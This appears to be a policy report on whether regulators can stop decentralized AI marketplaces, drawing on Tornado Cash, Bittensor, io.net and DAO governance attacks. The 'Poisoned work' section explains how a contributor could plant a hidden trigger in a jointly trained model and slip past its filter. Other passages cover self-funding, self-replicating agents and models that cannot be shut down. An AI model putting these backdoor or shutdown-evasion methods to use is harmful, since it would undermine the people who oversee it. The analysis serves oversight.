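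This gives developers a perverse incentive, because the safest design against US sanctions is one that nobody can fix when it causes harm. Tornado Cash's example would be much harder for an AI marketplace to follow, though. A mixer does one simple job and can run unchanged for years, while Bittensor needs frequent upgrades. If a marketplace's rules were frozen, nobody could change them when miners discovered a new way to cheat.

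The Treasury lifted the sanctions on 21 March 2025, citing a review of the "novel legal and policy issues" that such sanctions raise, according to Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2025). It then argued that the lawsuit was moot, and the users objected that it could not escape a judgment by lifting the sanctions, according to Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change*. The court never decided whether Tornado Cash as an organization could be sanctioned.

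The abstract of Cristodaro and colleagues' paper mentions a partial recovery in use, but their weekly data show none on any of the three chains by mid-June. Three months is a short time to judge. Users may have found other tools, or they may not have trusted the government's change of position.

### Prosecuting the developers

Governments have also prosecuted the people who wrote the code. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to five years and four months in prison. According to the court, he had developed and maintained Tornado Cash, a tool criminals used to launder more than $2 billion (District Court of Oost-Brabant, *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars*, 2024). He appealed within days (The Block, *Tornado Cash developer Alexey Pertsev appeals conviction*, 2024), and a court later let him leave prison while he worked on the appeal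 (Cointelegraph, *Tornado Cash dev gets Dutch court nod to leave prison amid appeal*). The appeal was apparently still open in 2026, when his lawyer discussed it at a conference (DeFi Education Fund, *Can Code Commit a Crime?*).

In August 2025, a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, another founder, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but it could not agree on the charges of laundering money and evading sanctions. The third founder, Roman Semenov, remains at large. When OFAC (2025) removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list, it kept Semenov on the list, with an address in Dubai, and dropped only one of its grounds for sanctioning him.

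The pools kept working through the arrests, trials and sentence, so they are a clear example of the incapacitation gap. Prosecution might still discourage other developers from giving up the key, though those who keep it can expect a court to ask why they didn't use it.

### Where an AI marketplace can be stopped

An AI marketplace has more parts than a mixer, and most of them are easier to stop.

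| Part | Who could stop it | What would survive |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger | On Bittensor, the foundation; on Ethereum, nobody acting alone | The models, the miners' machines and copies of the ledger |
| Contracts | Whoever can replace the code; nobody, if the code is immutable | All the work done off the chain |
| Front end | The company that runs it, or its web host | Direct access for skilled users, and copies of the site |
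| GPU suppliers | Each owner of the machines, or the cloud company that rents them out | The model files, which other machines can load |
| Model weights | Whoever holds them, but only before release | Every downloaded copy |
| Agents | Whoever holds an agent's keys or runs its machine | Copies of the agent's software, and any tokens it held |

Stopping the ledger would stop miners' pay, but they could keep computing because running a model doesn't require a blockchain. During the 2024 halt, nothing prevented miners' machines from answering prompts, although validators could not have posted new scores and nobody could have received new tokens. A long halt would therefore work like a funding cut, and miners with private customers could keep working through it.

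The contracts matter less on Bittensor than on Ethereum, because Bittensor's payment rules are part of the chain's program, which the keyholders can replace. If a marketplace instead used immutable contracts on Ethereum, a regulator would face the Tornado Cash problem again. Even then, the contracts would control only payments. No blockchain runs a large language model, so the models would run on machines that somebody owns.

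The front end looks like the best target. A Tornado Cash user needed the website for only a few minutes to make a deposit and again to withdraw it. An AI customer may send thousands of prompts a day and needs a service to pass them to working miners, collect the answers and handle billing. If the front end closed, a skilled customer might connect to miners directly, but a business would probably switch to another provider. Resellers such as OpenRouter are also ordinary companies that can drop the network as a supplier.

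### Can regulators starve an AI service?

Tornado Cash costs almost nothing to keep running, because Ethereum's computers run anyway, users pay for their own transactions, and an idle contract incurs no charges. An AI service needs expensive processors and electricity for as long as it operates, and its suppliers will leave if they aren't paid. It should therefore be easier to shut down by cutting off its funding.

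The token makes this argument stronger. Brownworth and colleagues found that TORN lost about 60% of its market value within days of the sanctions. The pools kept running because they didn't depend on TORN's value, but Bittensor's miners do depend on the value of its tokens. If TAO fell by 60% from its mid-November price, the new TAO issued each day would be worth about $276,000 instead of $690,000, and many miners could earn more by renting their processors out elsewhere. A regulator could put pressure on the price by telling exchanges to stop trading TAO, without acting on the network itself.

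Each person who leaves a mixer, however, makes it less private for everyone else, which encourages more people to leave. Cristodaro and colleagues compare this to a bank run. An AI service doesn't share this weakness, because a language model's answers don't depend on how many customers it has. Sanctions on an AI service might cause a steep fall in use at first, but the remaining customers would have less reason to leave.

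The more serious objection is that the model can move. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a miner could copy the open-weight model INTELLECT-3 to a new server in under half an hour:

212 gigabytes × 8 = 1,696 gigabits, or about 28 minutes

Smaller models don't even need a server. Hu and Rong give the example of a compressed 27-billion-parameter model running on a Mac Mini, a small desktop computer. At four bits per parameter, such a model takes up 13.5 gigabytes. Neither a cloud company nor a regulator watching data centers would know it was running.

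A miner who loses a supplier can easily move the model file, but serving a strong model to a large public takes many data-center processors, so the miner has to find another supplier with spare machines. Each move also breaks connections to customers. Regulators could probably shrink a large commercial service by cutting miners off from their suppliers. They would have little hope of stopping one person from running the same weights at home, which is enough for some kinds of misuse.

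### The No-Off Problem

Nobody can unilaterally halt a model that many people train together, whereas an ordinary lab can stop a training run because it owns the machines. Hu and Rong call this the "No-Off Problem", a term from a 2024 paper by Long, who named this kind of training "Protocol Learning" and described the problem as its central danger. If one contributor leaves because the model seems to be becoming dangerous, the others carry on, and the rules let a newcomer take the empty place.

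The word "unilaterally" matters because contributors could still stop a run if enough of them left together, as they might if the pay stopped. A regulator may struggle to reach that many people before others replace them.

Existing runs have not fully posed this problem, because Covenant AI and Pluralis could each have stalled its own run. A run would fully pose it only if rules that work unattended replaced such companies, and somebody would still have to deal with unexpected problems.

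Once training ends, a model whose weights stay divided among the workers, as in the Agora run, might be easier to stop than a published one, because it needs every slice to run. If Agora's 330 machines had held its seven slices in equal numbers, about 47 would have had each slice, and losing all the machines with any one slice would have disabled the model. This assumes nobody kept a spare copy, and Pluralis did save copies during training. Still, for a regulator worried about the No-Off Problem, releasing the full weights is a greater concern than splitting them.

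### Agents that pay their own way

Spore.fun, the experiment with self-reproducing AI agents, was an attempt to remove the owner as well. Each agent issues its own token and uses the proceeds to pay for its sealed hardware. When the total value of an agent's token passes a set level, it creates a new agent. The offspring differ at random in how they phrase their prompts, how often they post and how they handle money, which Hu and Rong describe as a form of mutation.

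Hu and Rong argue that cutting off funds, the traditional way to stop a project, loses its force when an agent earns its own income. No sponsor can withdraw such an agent's budget, but the agents' income depended on people willing to buy their tokens, most likely as a speculation, and speculators often lose interest. An agent whose token became worthless could not pay its rent.

The agents also depended on machines that other people owned. An owner couldn't see inside the sealed hardware but could still switch the machine off. An agent with savings and a backup might start again on another machine, if somebody was willing to rent it one.

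## Does pseudonymity put contributors out of reach?

Pseudonymity does not keep contributors out of reach for long if they need to turn their tokens into ordinary money. Investigators traced much of the TAO stolen from Bittensor users in 2024 to accounts at named exchanges, and a company representing the victims sued three men less than seven months after the last theft. The men deny the allegations. No court had ruled on them by November 2025, and prosecutors do not appear to have filed criminal charges.

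A thief is easier to trace than most contributors, because stolen money leaves a trail and the victims will pay someone to follow it. A person who registers nonexistent machines or plants a hidden behavior in a model may leave much less of a trail.

### What an address gives away

A wallet address is a string of characters derived from a cryptographic key. Anyone can look it up on the ledger and see every payment it sent or received, with the amount, the time and the address at the other end. On Bittensor they can also see which subnet the account worked on and what it earned. The ledger doesn't show the holder's name or country, or whether the same person holds other addresses.

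Investigators therefore try to attach a person to one address and work outward from there. Exchanges are the most useful place to start. They usually collect identity documents and give each customer a separate deposit address, so a payment to that address points to one account. Payment patterns can also help link addresses. For example, if one address supplied the first funds for two others, all three may have the same owner.

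Network data can also help identify a contributor. Many Bittensor miners publish an internet address so that validators can reach them, and the address may belong to a hosting company that knows who its customer is. io.net's *Privacy Policy* lets the computing marketplace record users' internet addresses and disclose personal information when the law requires it. Users can hide their addresses by connecting through a relay service, but they have to do so every time.

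### The hunt for the Bittensor thieves

The thefts began a month before the July 2024 raid that led to the emergency halt. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of California in *JustM2J LLC v. Brewer* (2025), the plaintiff alleges that the attackers took 61,793.9 TAO, worth about $30 million at early 2025 prices, from 32 wallets. One wallet lost 28,368 TAO on 1 June.

The Opentensor Foundation hired a blockchain investigator in July. According to the court's February 2025 order, he reported that the stolen funds went over a bridge to Ethereum, into ether and a dollar-pegged coin, and on to dozens of deposit addresses at exchanges including Binance, WhiteBIT and HTX. Of the 32,395 TAO taken on 2 July, 60% went to addresses at two exchanges, with 11,100 going to MEXC and 8,295 to KuCoin. The remaining 13,000 matches Manifold's figure for the amount sent over the bridge.

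Some of the money went into Railgun, a privacy tool similar to Tornado Cash, and the plaintiff said the part taken in July could not be traced any further. In October 2025, the pseudonymous investigator ZachXBT claimed to have traced withdrawals from Railgun. According to Protos' *ZachXBT cracks Railgun privacy to expose Bittensor hacker*, almost $5 million had gone in, and he matched deposits to withdrawals by their timing and amounts. Unlike Tornado Cash, Railgun lets users choose their own amounts, so anyone who deposits an unusual amount and soon withdraws the same amount is easy to spot.

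ZachXBT then followed the money into anime-themed NFTs, tokens that each represent a single item such as a picture. BeInCrypto reports that the buyers spent more than $100,000 on them, and that ZachXBT could not definitively accuse some of the holders. One address in the chain of transfers had received money from an address belonging to a defendant in the lawsuit. Protos reports that the defendant admits owning the wallets ZachXBT identified but denies any part in the theft.

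The ledger was only part of the case against the three men. According to the court's August 2025 order, the plaintiff alleges that two of them had worked on Bittensor as developers, that one was among only six people with the key for uploading the foundation's software, and that the subnet they ran together told its users to install the poisoned version on the day it appeared. Most of these clues came from the foundation's knowledge of its own staff, and it would have had far fewer about an ordinary miner, whom nobody hired.

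Tracing the money was also much quicker than getting a court to act on it. In February 2025 the judge refused to freeze the accounts because the plaintiff had waited months to ask and had not shown that the named men would be unable to pay damages. Binance also pools its customers' funds, so a freeze there could have affected uninvolved customers. The judge allowed subpoenas to ten exchanges for account holders' names, street addresses, phone numbers and email addresses. In August the case still had an unidentified "John Doe" defendant, and Coinbase had paused its response to a later subpoena while the two sides argued. The defense said nobody had traced any stolen funds to the men.

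In November, more than 16 months after the last theft, the judge let part of the case go ahead, including claims under the federal wiretap law (Bloomberg Law, *Alleged $30 Million Bittensor Thieves Must Face Wiretap Claims*, 2025). He did not decide who the thieves were. Experts for the two sides disagreed about whether one wallet belonged to a laundering service, and the plaintiff claimed only that certain wallets were "associated with" two of the defendants. The judge also declined to treat a website's copy of the ledger, offered by the defense, as beyond dispute. Regulators probably can't rely on a blockchain to settle disputes about identity.

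Prosecutors can get further. A Manhattan jury took about two hours to convict a Maryland cybersecurity consultant of stealing more than $53 million from Uranium Finance, a crypto exchange, according to Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist*. His lawyers had argued that the government could not show "whose fingers were on the keyboard" (Law360's *CyberSec Pro Stole $53M In Uranium Finance Heist, Jury Told*). The theft took place in 2021, so even this successful case took years. That delay may be acceptable for punishing a theft, but it makes prosecution of little use for stopping a model that is doing harm now.

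### Machines that did not exist

In April 2024, io.net discovered that most of the graphics processors listed on its network did not exist. The company was about to distribute its new token, IO, and suppliers expected a share for the machines they connected, so people faked connections from machines they did not have. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many participants to gain rewards or influence.

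Protos' *Solana project CEO says 'sybil attackers' gamed metric hoping for airdrop* reports that io.net's network had recently shown more than half a million nodes. Tests reduced this to 120,000 "verified" ones, but cheats had beaten those tests as well. io.net finally settled on about 12,000 real processors, which means that about nine in ten of the "verified" nodes were fake.

The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem* quotes Ahmad Shadid, then the chief executive, as saying that about 1.8 million fake processors tried to connect. The figure comes from a company that was being criticized for its own numbers, had raised $30 million at a billion-dollar valuation a month earlier, and would look better if it had been attacked than if it had been careless. ABMedia's *io.net回應攻擊事件* (2024), a Chinese-language report, adds that active connections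 fell from 600,000 to 10,000 after a security update. Part of that drop came from real machines whose owners had not yet restarted and updated their software.

Io.net added firewalls and patches, and its dashboard began to separate connected machines from verified ones, according to Cryptonews' *Io.net CEO Details Recent Sybil Attack and New Security Measures*. Today io.net tests every machine hourly. The machine must guess repeatedly until it finds a number that fits a set pattern, and the answer takes only one calculation to check. A second test measures memory, so a cheap card cannot pass for an expensive one of similar speed.

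Suppliers who want rewards must also deposit at least 200 IO per card. At that rate, 1.8 million fake cards would require 360 million IO, more than the 300 million the network plans to issue over 20 years.

These fixes work without anyone's name, which suits a network that mainly needs to avoid paying for fake machines. They would not help a regulator who wanted to fine the culprits. Shadid himself blamed only "someone or some group". The tests also can't show how many people own the 12,000 real machines, because a single owner with a warehouse full of processors would pass every test.

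### Poisoned work

A harmful contribution is harder to catch than a fake one because it can do well on everything that is measured. Gauntlet, the filter used for Covenant-72B, could therefore have passed an update that also trained the model to misbehave when a particular phrase appeared in its input.

A contributor may need very little data to poison a model. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple trigger that made the model produce gibberish. The number was about the same for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of how much clean text they were trained on.

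Each Covenant contributor processed 30 steps of 192 text sequences in a round:

30 × 192 = 5,760 sequences, of which 250 is about 4.3%

If each poisoned document filled one sequence, a saboteur could have fit all 250 into one of the run's roughly 5,500 rounds and done the other 96% of their work in that round honestly. Gauntlet would probably have scored the result well. The attack might still have failed, because the run averaged each update with about 16 others and discarded most of the numbers in it, and because Covenant-72B is over five times larger than the largest model in the study. But a saboteur could also have repeated the poison in later rounds.

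Reinforcement learning has a similar weakness. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen showed in late 2025 that dishonest participants who share poisoned answers can corrupt honest participants' models in as few as 50 training steps. They also proposed defenses that stopped up to 100% of their attacks. Better checks are therefore worth having, but they can miss a secret trigger because the attacker chooses it and the checker may not know what to look for.

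The fake Bittensor update is a useful comparison, even though it came through a software library rather than from a miner. Manifold found changes in only one file, and the package otherwise worked normally. Nobody noticed for six weeks, even though programmers could have read the altered code, which they can't do with a model's 72 billion parameters.

If somebody discovered a trigger after release, the ledger would show which accounts held places on the subnet, but not which one planted the trigger, because each training round mixed their work together. If the organizers had kept every separate update, they could in principle repeat parts of the training without each suspect and see when the trigger disappeared, though this would be expensive. Even then, they would have only a key. To link it to a person, they would still need help from an exchange or a hosting company, or a mistake by the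 saboteur, and exchanges would have nothing to report if the saboteur never sold the tokens.

Miners that serve finished models pose the same problem on a smaller scale. Validators would give full marks to an altered model that misbehaves only in response to one phrase.

### Customers and suppliers who are not allowed in

Sanctions and export controls depend on who somebody is and where they are, so testing a person's machine can't replace identifying the person. A sanctioned group could earn tokens as a miner. A customer in a country barred from buying advanced chips could rent them over the internet, and a supplier there could rent out chips that should never have reached the country. Bittensor's own registration step does not check for any of this.

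io.net's published guides for suppliers mainly cover hardware testing. Customers can pay by card, which identifies them to a bank, but they can also pay from a crypto wallet, possibly without anyone knowing who they are.

The ordinary market is less strict than this comparison might suggest. GMI Cloud's *Sanctions and Export Control Compliance Policy* (2026) requires customers and suppliers to promise that they are not under sanctions or located in a sanctioned territory. According to ConductAtlas' *Export Controls and Sanctions Compliance*, RunPod, which also rents out processors, asks its users for a similar declaration and can close the accounts of those who lie. These declarations don't verify anything, and a customer can make them falsely. Still, the customer has a contract with a company that a regulator can find, and the company has a legal reason to investigate when something looks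 wrong.

Expensive hardware also makes anonymity harder. Covenant AI expected contributors to bring servers that cost several hundred thousand dollars each. Few people own one privately, and those who rent one deal with a provider that may be able to identify them. A regulator worried about large training runs could start with the sellers and data centers.

Location is a little easier to check than identity. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a machine that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometers away:

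(10 ÷ 2) × 200 = 1,000 kilometers

Someone trying to cheat a location test based on response time can add delay but can't remove it. However, a relay near the tester could answer for a distant machine, unless only the chip being tested holds the key needed to answer.

### Sealed hardware

Trusted execution environments, or TEEs, can hold such a key. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When a program loads into the chip's sealed area, the chip computes a short fingerprint of the code and signs it. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's records, then compares the fingerprint with the one for the expected code. If both match, the expected program is running, even if the machine's owner would prefer otherwise.

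Regulators could use this to check compliance. If a rule required a marketplace to run a particular safety filter, each miner could prove that the filter was running without revealing its own identity. An inspector could also confirm that a service used the model it advertised and not a retrained copy.

But the same seal keeps the machine's owner from reading what passes through. io.net sells such a service and promises to store none of the customer's data. That gives a hospital with patient records a reason to use it, but it also means the machine's owner has no prompts to give an investigator, even under a court order. The proof shows only which program ran, not whether a language model wrote a poem or helped plan a crime.

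The proofs produced by trusted execution environments (TEEs) are also less reliable on an open market than in a guarded data center. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract its signing keys using equipment that cost less than $1,000, then forge the proofs. On a permissionless network, the person with that access is the stranger whose honesty the proof is supposed to guarantee. A regulator should therefore trust the proof more when a reputable data center houses the machine, but this brings back some of the reliance on known companies that TEEs were meant to remove.

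### Discipline without names

Several measures make a pseudonymous contributor behave better without revealing who it is, and the simplest is a deposit. On io.net, a supplier with eight Nvidia H100 chips must deposit 16,000 IO to earn rewards. The company can take part of the deposit if the supplier fakes a machine or tampers with data, though the supplier can appeal. Withdrawing the deposit takes 14 days, which gives the company time to find a problem before the supplier gets the money back.

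A deposit deters cheating only if it is large enough for the chance of getting caught. If *p* is that chance, *g* the gain from cheating undetected and *D* the deposit lost on detection, cheating stops paying when:

D > g × (1 − p) ÷ p

If one cheat in ten is caught, the deposit has to be more than nine times the gain to deter cheating. Fake machines now fail hourly tests, so the chance of being caught, *p*, is high and a modest deposit is enough. For a hidden trigger, *p* may be close to zero, and the gain may come from outside the network, for instance from a government that wants a back door in a popular model. No deposit that honest contributors could afford would deter that kind of cheating.

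Reputation systems, such as Gauntlet's running ratings, work similarly, by giving an account a history worth keeping. But a patient saboteur can build a good record first, or buy an account that already has one.

Proof of personhood is meant to limit each person to one account, for example by scanning eyes or having people vouch for one another. It would keep a banned miner from rejoining under a new key. But people can pass the test and then rent out their accounts, and the limit fits poorly with a market where one legitimate company may own a thousand machines.

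| Measure | What it establishes | Does it give a regulator a name? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware test | The machine exists and is fast enough | No |
| Deposit | The account has money to lose | No, but the deposit came from an address that investigators can trace |
| Reputation | The account has behaved well so far | No |
| Proof of personhood | One person has one account | Usually not, by design |
| TEE proof | Which program ran | No |
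| Identity check | Who opened the account | Yes, unless the documents are false or borrowed |

Only the last of these helps a regulator who needs to serve an order or bring a charge, but it shuts out people without accepted documents and exposes those with good reasons to stay unnamed, such as dissidents. It also creates a store of passports that could be stolen. Protos reports that the cheats in the io.net attack exploited a leak of user IDs to display fake machines, which makes the company a doubtful choice to hold passports.

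The Bittensor lawsuit suggests a more careful approach. The judge let the plaintiff ask the exchanges for contact details but not for copies of identity documents or transaction histories, and gave account holders 14 days to object before any exchange disclosed their details. Marketplaces could copy this by having a licensed outside firm check each contributor once and issue a credential showing only that the person passed. The marketplace would never see the identity documents, and the firm would release the contributor's name on a court order. The firm's records could still leak, and a sanctioned buyer could still pay somebody else to sign up. But a regulator investigating a suspicious account could ask one firm instead of ten exchanges.

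## Can token voting make a network keep safety rules?

If no company is responsible for a network, its token holders would have to adopt and enforce safety rules. DAOs have made decisions by token vote since 2016, and their record is discouraging. Few holders vote, a handful of accounts can usually decide the result, and attackers have several times gained control by spending far less than it was worth. Even honest voters would tend to put the token's price ahead of protecting people who own no tokens.

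### Few holders vote, and fewer decide

*Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 54 DAOs, collected in October 2026. In the median DAO, the votes cast on recent proposals came to 4.3% of the token supply. Many DAOs let token holders assign their votes to a delegate. The largest delegate typically had about 42% of all delegated votes, and the ten largest together had about 98%.

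Most DAOs also have a quorum, a minimum number of votes for a valid result. Madhwal and colleagues could calculate how many delegates were needed to reach the quorum in 38 of the DAOs. In 24 of those, one delegate was enough, though others could still outvote that delegate. In 11 more DAOs, the quorum exceeded the total votes that holders had delegated, so nothing could pass until more holders took part. A network in that state could not adopt a safety rule even if every delegate voted for it.

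These figures cover only DAOs that vote through one platform, Tally, and one person may control several accounts. But *SoK: Attacks on DAOs* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024) found similar turnout, about 5% of supply, in a different sample of 26 DAOs. Apathy may not be the only cause of concentration. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) examined 48 DAOs and found that registration, staking and delegation, which designers introduced to improve security or participation, also concentrate votes.

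Insiders have enough votes to decide alone in only a minority of DAOs. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites an analysis in which founders, developers and other insiders could on average steer 7.54% of 872 DAOs, or about 66. A regulator might prefer those 66, because insiders are easier to find than anonymous investors.

### The DAO: waiting for a vote

The DAO, the first well-known DAO, was an investment fund on Ethereum whose members voted on what to finance. It held about 11.5 million ether. On 17 June 2016, an attacker exploited a bug that allowed repeated withdrawals of the same money and took about 3.6 million ether, then worth some $50 million. Developers had proposed fixes by 14 June, but members had not yet approved them.

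The fund's rules held the stolen money in a separate account for 28 days, which gave Ethereum's users time to argue about what to do. Some wanted to accept whatever the code had allowed, but most wanted to reverse the theft. On 20 July, they switched to a version of the ledger that moved the money to an address where investors could reclaim it.

This was a fork, in which a blockchain splits into two that follow different rules. A minority refused to switch and kept the original ledger running as Ethereum Classic, which still exists. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (Ballandies, Spychiger and colleagues, 2026) compares forking to moving to another district because you dislike a local policy.

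The DAO rescue shows that people can overrule supposedly unchangeable code when enough of them care. They had good reason to care, since The DAO had attracted nearly 14% of all ether. Although a fork can return stolen money, it can't recall a model that people have downloaded.

### Beanstalk: borrowing a majority

Beanstalk issued a stablecoin, a token meant to stay worth one dollar, and gave votes to people who deposited money. Proposals normally took effect only after voting closed. An emergency procedure let a proposal take effect after a day if at least two thirds of the votes supported it.

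On 16 April 2022, an attacker submitted two proposals to Beanstalk, one to send its funds to an account they controlled and another to donate $250,000 to Ukraine. The next day they took out a flash loan, which is a loan without collateral that the borrower must repay within the same transaction. If the borrower doesn't repay, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction, so the lender risks very little.

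If everyone else has H votes, an attacker with x votes reaches two thirds when:

x ÷ (x + H) ≥ 2/3, which means x ≥ 2H

The attacker therefore needed twice as many votes as all the other depositors combined. Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* explains that the emergency procedure counted the votes held at that instant, so a majority that lasted only one transaction was enough.

gmhacker.eth, in *Hack Analysis*, breaks the loan down into $1 billion from Aave, a lending service, and about $44 million from two exchanges. *The Decentralized Financial Crisis*, which described this kind of attack in 2020, gives Aave's fee at the time as 0.09%. If that rate still applied, the sums were roughly these:

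| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Share of votes needed | Two thirds |
| Money borrowed | $1,044 million |
| Fee on the Aave loan | $0.9 million |
| Total loss | $182 million |
| Attacker's gain | $77 million |

The attacker made about $85 for every dollar of that fee. The loss was much larger than the gain because it included Beanstalk's own coins. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) reports about $77 million in stolen assets other than those coins and says the team destroyed the coins left in the attacker's contract. Fortune (2022) puts the gain at $80 million and says the attacker emptied the account in 13 seconds.

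The one-day wait gave people time to examine the proposal, but nobody stopped it. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that Omniscia, a security firm that had audited Beanstalk, blamed a flaw in the voting system that attackers could exploit with flash loans. Omniscia also said the code in use differed from the code it had audited, but the developers disputed its account. After the theft, the developers shut down voting and paused the whole system. According to gmhacker.eth, a community-run multisig then replaced the token vote.

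### Tornado Cash: a proposal that lied

No one could control the pools of Tornado Cash, the sanctioned mixer, but its DAO still held tokens and ran the parts that could be changed. On 20 May 2023, the DAO's members approved an upgrade whose author had presented it as a copy of an earlier one. The Block's *Attacker uses malicious proposal to take over Tornado Cash governance* (2023) reports that the author had added a function and used it to give themselves 1.2 million votes.

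The added function let the author delete the approved program and put another in its place, as Feichtinger and colleagues explain. The code that ran was therefore not the code members had approved. The attacker took 483,000 TORN, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (2023). They swapped most of it for ether worth $890,000 and kept TORN worth about $160,000. The total of about $1.05 million is consistent with Fortune's (2023) figure of more than $1 million.

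The attacker then proposed giving control back, and members approved this on 26 May by 517,000 votes to none. They recovered their DAO because the attacker chose to return it. The same trick could be used against a safety rule, because few voters can check whether an "update" to a model filter leaves the filter in place.

### Compound's Proposal 289: winning by the rules

In July 2024, an investor known as Humpy and his group, the Golden Boys, asked the DAO of Compound, a lending service, to put 499,000 COMP tokens, 5% of its treasury, into an investment product they had designed. The request involved no hacking. The group said the product would earn a return for COMP holders, but critics said it would give the group control of the money.

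The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* reports that the proposal passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636, after the group behind it had allegedly bought large numbers of tokens on the open market. Voting ran from late Thursday to Sunday. Only 57 addresses took part, according to Rekt's *The Humpy Dance*. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Compound DAO passes $24 million proposal in alleged governance attack* reports that this was the group's third attempt, after defeats in May and earlier in July.

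The 499,000 COMP tokens were valued at $24 million, or about $48 each. At that price, the winning votes represented roughly $33 million in tokens, and the margin of 48,555 votes represented only about $2.3 million. The proposal would have given the group control of tokens equal to 73% of the votes cast for it. Unchained reports that some people estimated this would be enough to influence later votes.

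The Golden Boys soon agreed to rescind the proposal, after delegates had prepared countermeasures. Whether this was an attack or just politics is debatable, since the group followed every rule. The distinction hardly matters for safety, because opponents of a safety rule could also keep bringing it back to a vote until they won on a quiet weekend.

### When does capturing a vote pay?

An attack makes financial sense when:

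p × G > C

where *G* is what the attacker can take, *p* is the chance of success, and *C* is the cost of gaining control. The cost depends on the method. Someone who buys $10 million of tokens and resells them for $7 million after the vote has paid $3 million for control, plus trading fees. Borrowing avoids the fall in price, and a flash loan avoids even the need for collateral. Deceiving the voters can cost almost nothing.

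Feichtinger and colleagues compared the value of DAO treasuries with the value of each DAO's delegated votes. They excluded each DAO's own token from its treasury because the token's price would probably collapse after an attack. At the end of March 2024, Ampleforth's treasury was worth about 5.1 times all its delegated votes. A group with just over half of those votes could in principle have taken assets worth ten times its own tokens. In any DAO, such a group profits even if its tokens become worthless, as long as the treasury is worth more than half the delegated votes.

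Ampleforth was unusual, and the researchers knew of no majority that had robbed a DAO in this way. Many delegates are publicly known and could face prosecution. But delegates vote with other people's tokens, so they lose little when the price falls, and bribing them may be cheaper than bribing owners.

A group that could rewrite an AI marketplace's payment rules might gain more by redirecting future payments than by stealing from a treasury once. Bittensor, for example, issues about $250 million of new TAO a year.

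### Ocean Protocol leaves its alliance

AI networks have also had governance disputes. In 2024 Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and Ocean Protocol, which runs a market for data, formed the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance and agreed to merge their tokens into Fetch.ai's token, FET. Ocean's foundation withdrew from the alliance in October 2025.

Humayun Sheikh, Fetch.ai's chief executive, accused Ocean of converting about 661 million OCEAN tokens intended for its community into FET and moving much of it to exchanges. At the merger's rate of about 0.433 FET per OCEAN:

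661 million × 0.433 ≈ 286 million FET

Ocean called the accusations unfounded. In November 2025 Fetch.ai and several token holders sued it in New York.

Whoever is right, no vote in the alliance could have settled the dispute, because one project's token holders cannot bind the people who control another's treasury. A shared safety rule would have the same weakness, since a member that found it too expensive could leave.

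### Would voters block a dangerous but profitable model?

Suppose that nobody attacks the vote and every holder understands the proposal. A network's tokens are worth $1 billion, and one popular model accounts for 5% of that value, or $50 million. The model also has a 1% chance of helping someone cause $20 billion of damage. These numbers are invented, but they show how the incentives work:

- **Expected harm to outsiders:** 1% × $20 billion = $200 million
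- **Most that holders can expect to lose from a disaster:** 1% × $1 billion = $10 million
- **Cost to holders of blocking the model:** $50 million

Society would be much better off if the model were blocked, but holders who cared only about money would keep it. Their tokens cannot fall below zero in value, so damage beyond $1 billion does not affect their decision. They would vote to block the model only if they thought the chance of disaster was above 5% and that a disaster would make their tokens worthless.

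Shareholders also have limited liability, but a company has directors with legal duties and executives whom prosecutors can charge. Token holders who vote on a network's rules may have no such duties and face no such charges unless a court treats voters as personally liable.

Some holders would surely vote on principle. Others might fear that exchanges would drop the token after a scandal, which would bring their interests closer to the public's. Token voting is most likely to work when the harm falls on the voters. *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023) reports that holders at Balancer, a trading service, voted to close a pool that was generating tokens for Humpy. That pool was costing the other holders money, whereas the victims of a dangerous AI model might own no tokens.

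Low turnout makes a vote cheaper to win. At the median turnout of 4.3%, a majority of the votes cast requires only about 2.15% of the supply, or $21.5 million of tokens in this example. The miners who serve the model have a strong reason to gather those votes, while small holders have little reason even to read the proposal.

**Delay** also favors whoever wants to keep selling. Under the settings that Uniswap, a large crypto exchange, had in March 2024, a proposal waited 13,140 blocks before voting began, and voting lasted another 40,320:

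53,460 blocks × 12 seconds ≈ 7.4 days

A network with the same timetable would need over a week to approve a ban, while a miner could copy a model such as INTELLECT-3 in about half an hour. Requiring approval before the network could list any model would help, because delay would then keep dangerous models out. But delay would also keep out harmless ones, and sellers would have a reason to buy approval.

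The last obstacle is that people who lose a vote can leave. When a large group of holders in Nouns, another DAO, became unhappy with it, they formed a fork and took their share of the treasury. This protects a minority's money well. In an AI marketplace, however, people who lost a safety vote could copy the software, download the same open-weight model and start again. They would need to attract customers and convince people that the new token had value, so a ban would still hurt them. But Ethereum Classic shows that a determined minority can keep going anyway.

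### Defences, and who gains power from them

DAOs have developed several defences against bad votes, nearly all of which give a smaller group the power to act when the voters do not.

| Defence | What it does | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before a decision takes effect | Gives people time to examine it | Whoever can cancel the decision |
| Veto | Blocks a proposal despite the vote | The people holding the veto |
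| Emergency pause | Stops part of the system at once | The people holding the pause key |
| Elected council | Makes urgent decisions between votes | Its members, and the large holders who elect them |
| One vote per person | Stops rich holders from outvoting everyone | Whoever decides who counts as a person |

Delays work well against flash loans. A loan that lasts one transaction is useless if the system records everyone's votes before the attacker can borrow, or carries out decisions only after voting ends. Beanstalk's ordinary procedure had this protection, but the attacker succeeded by using its emergency procedure.

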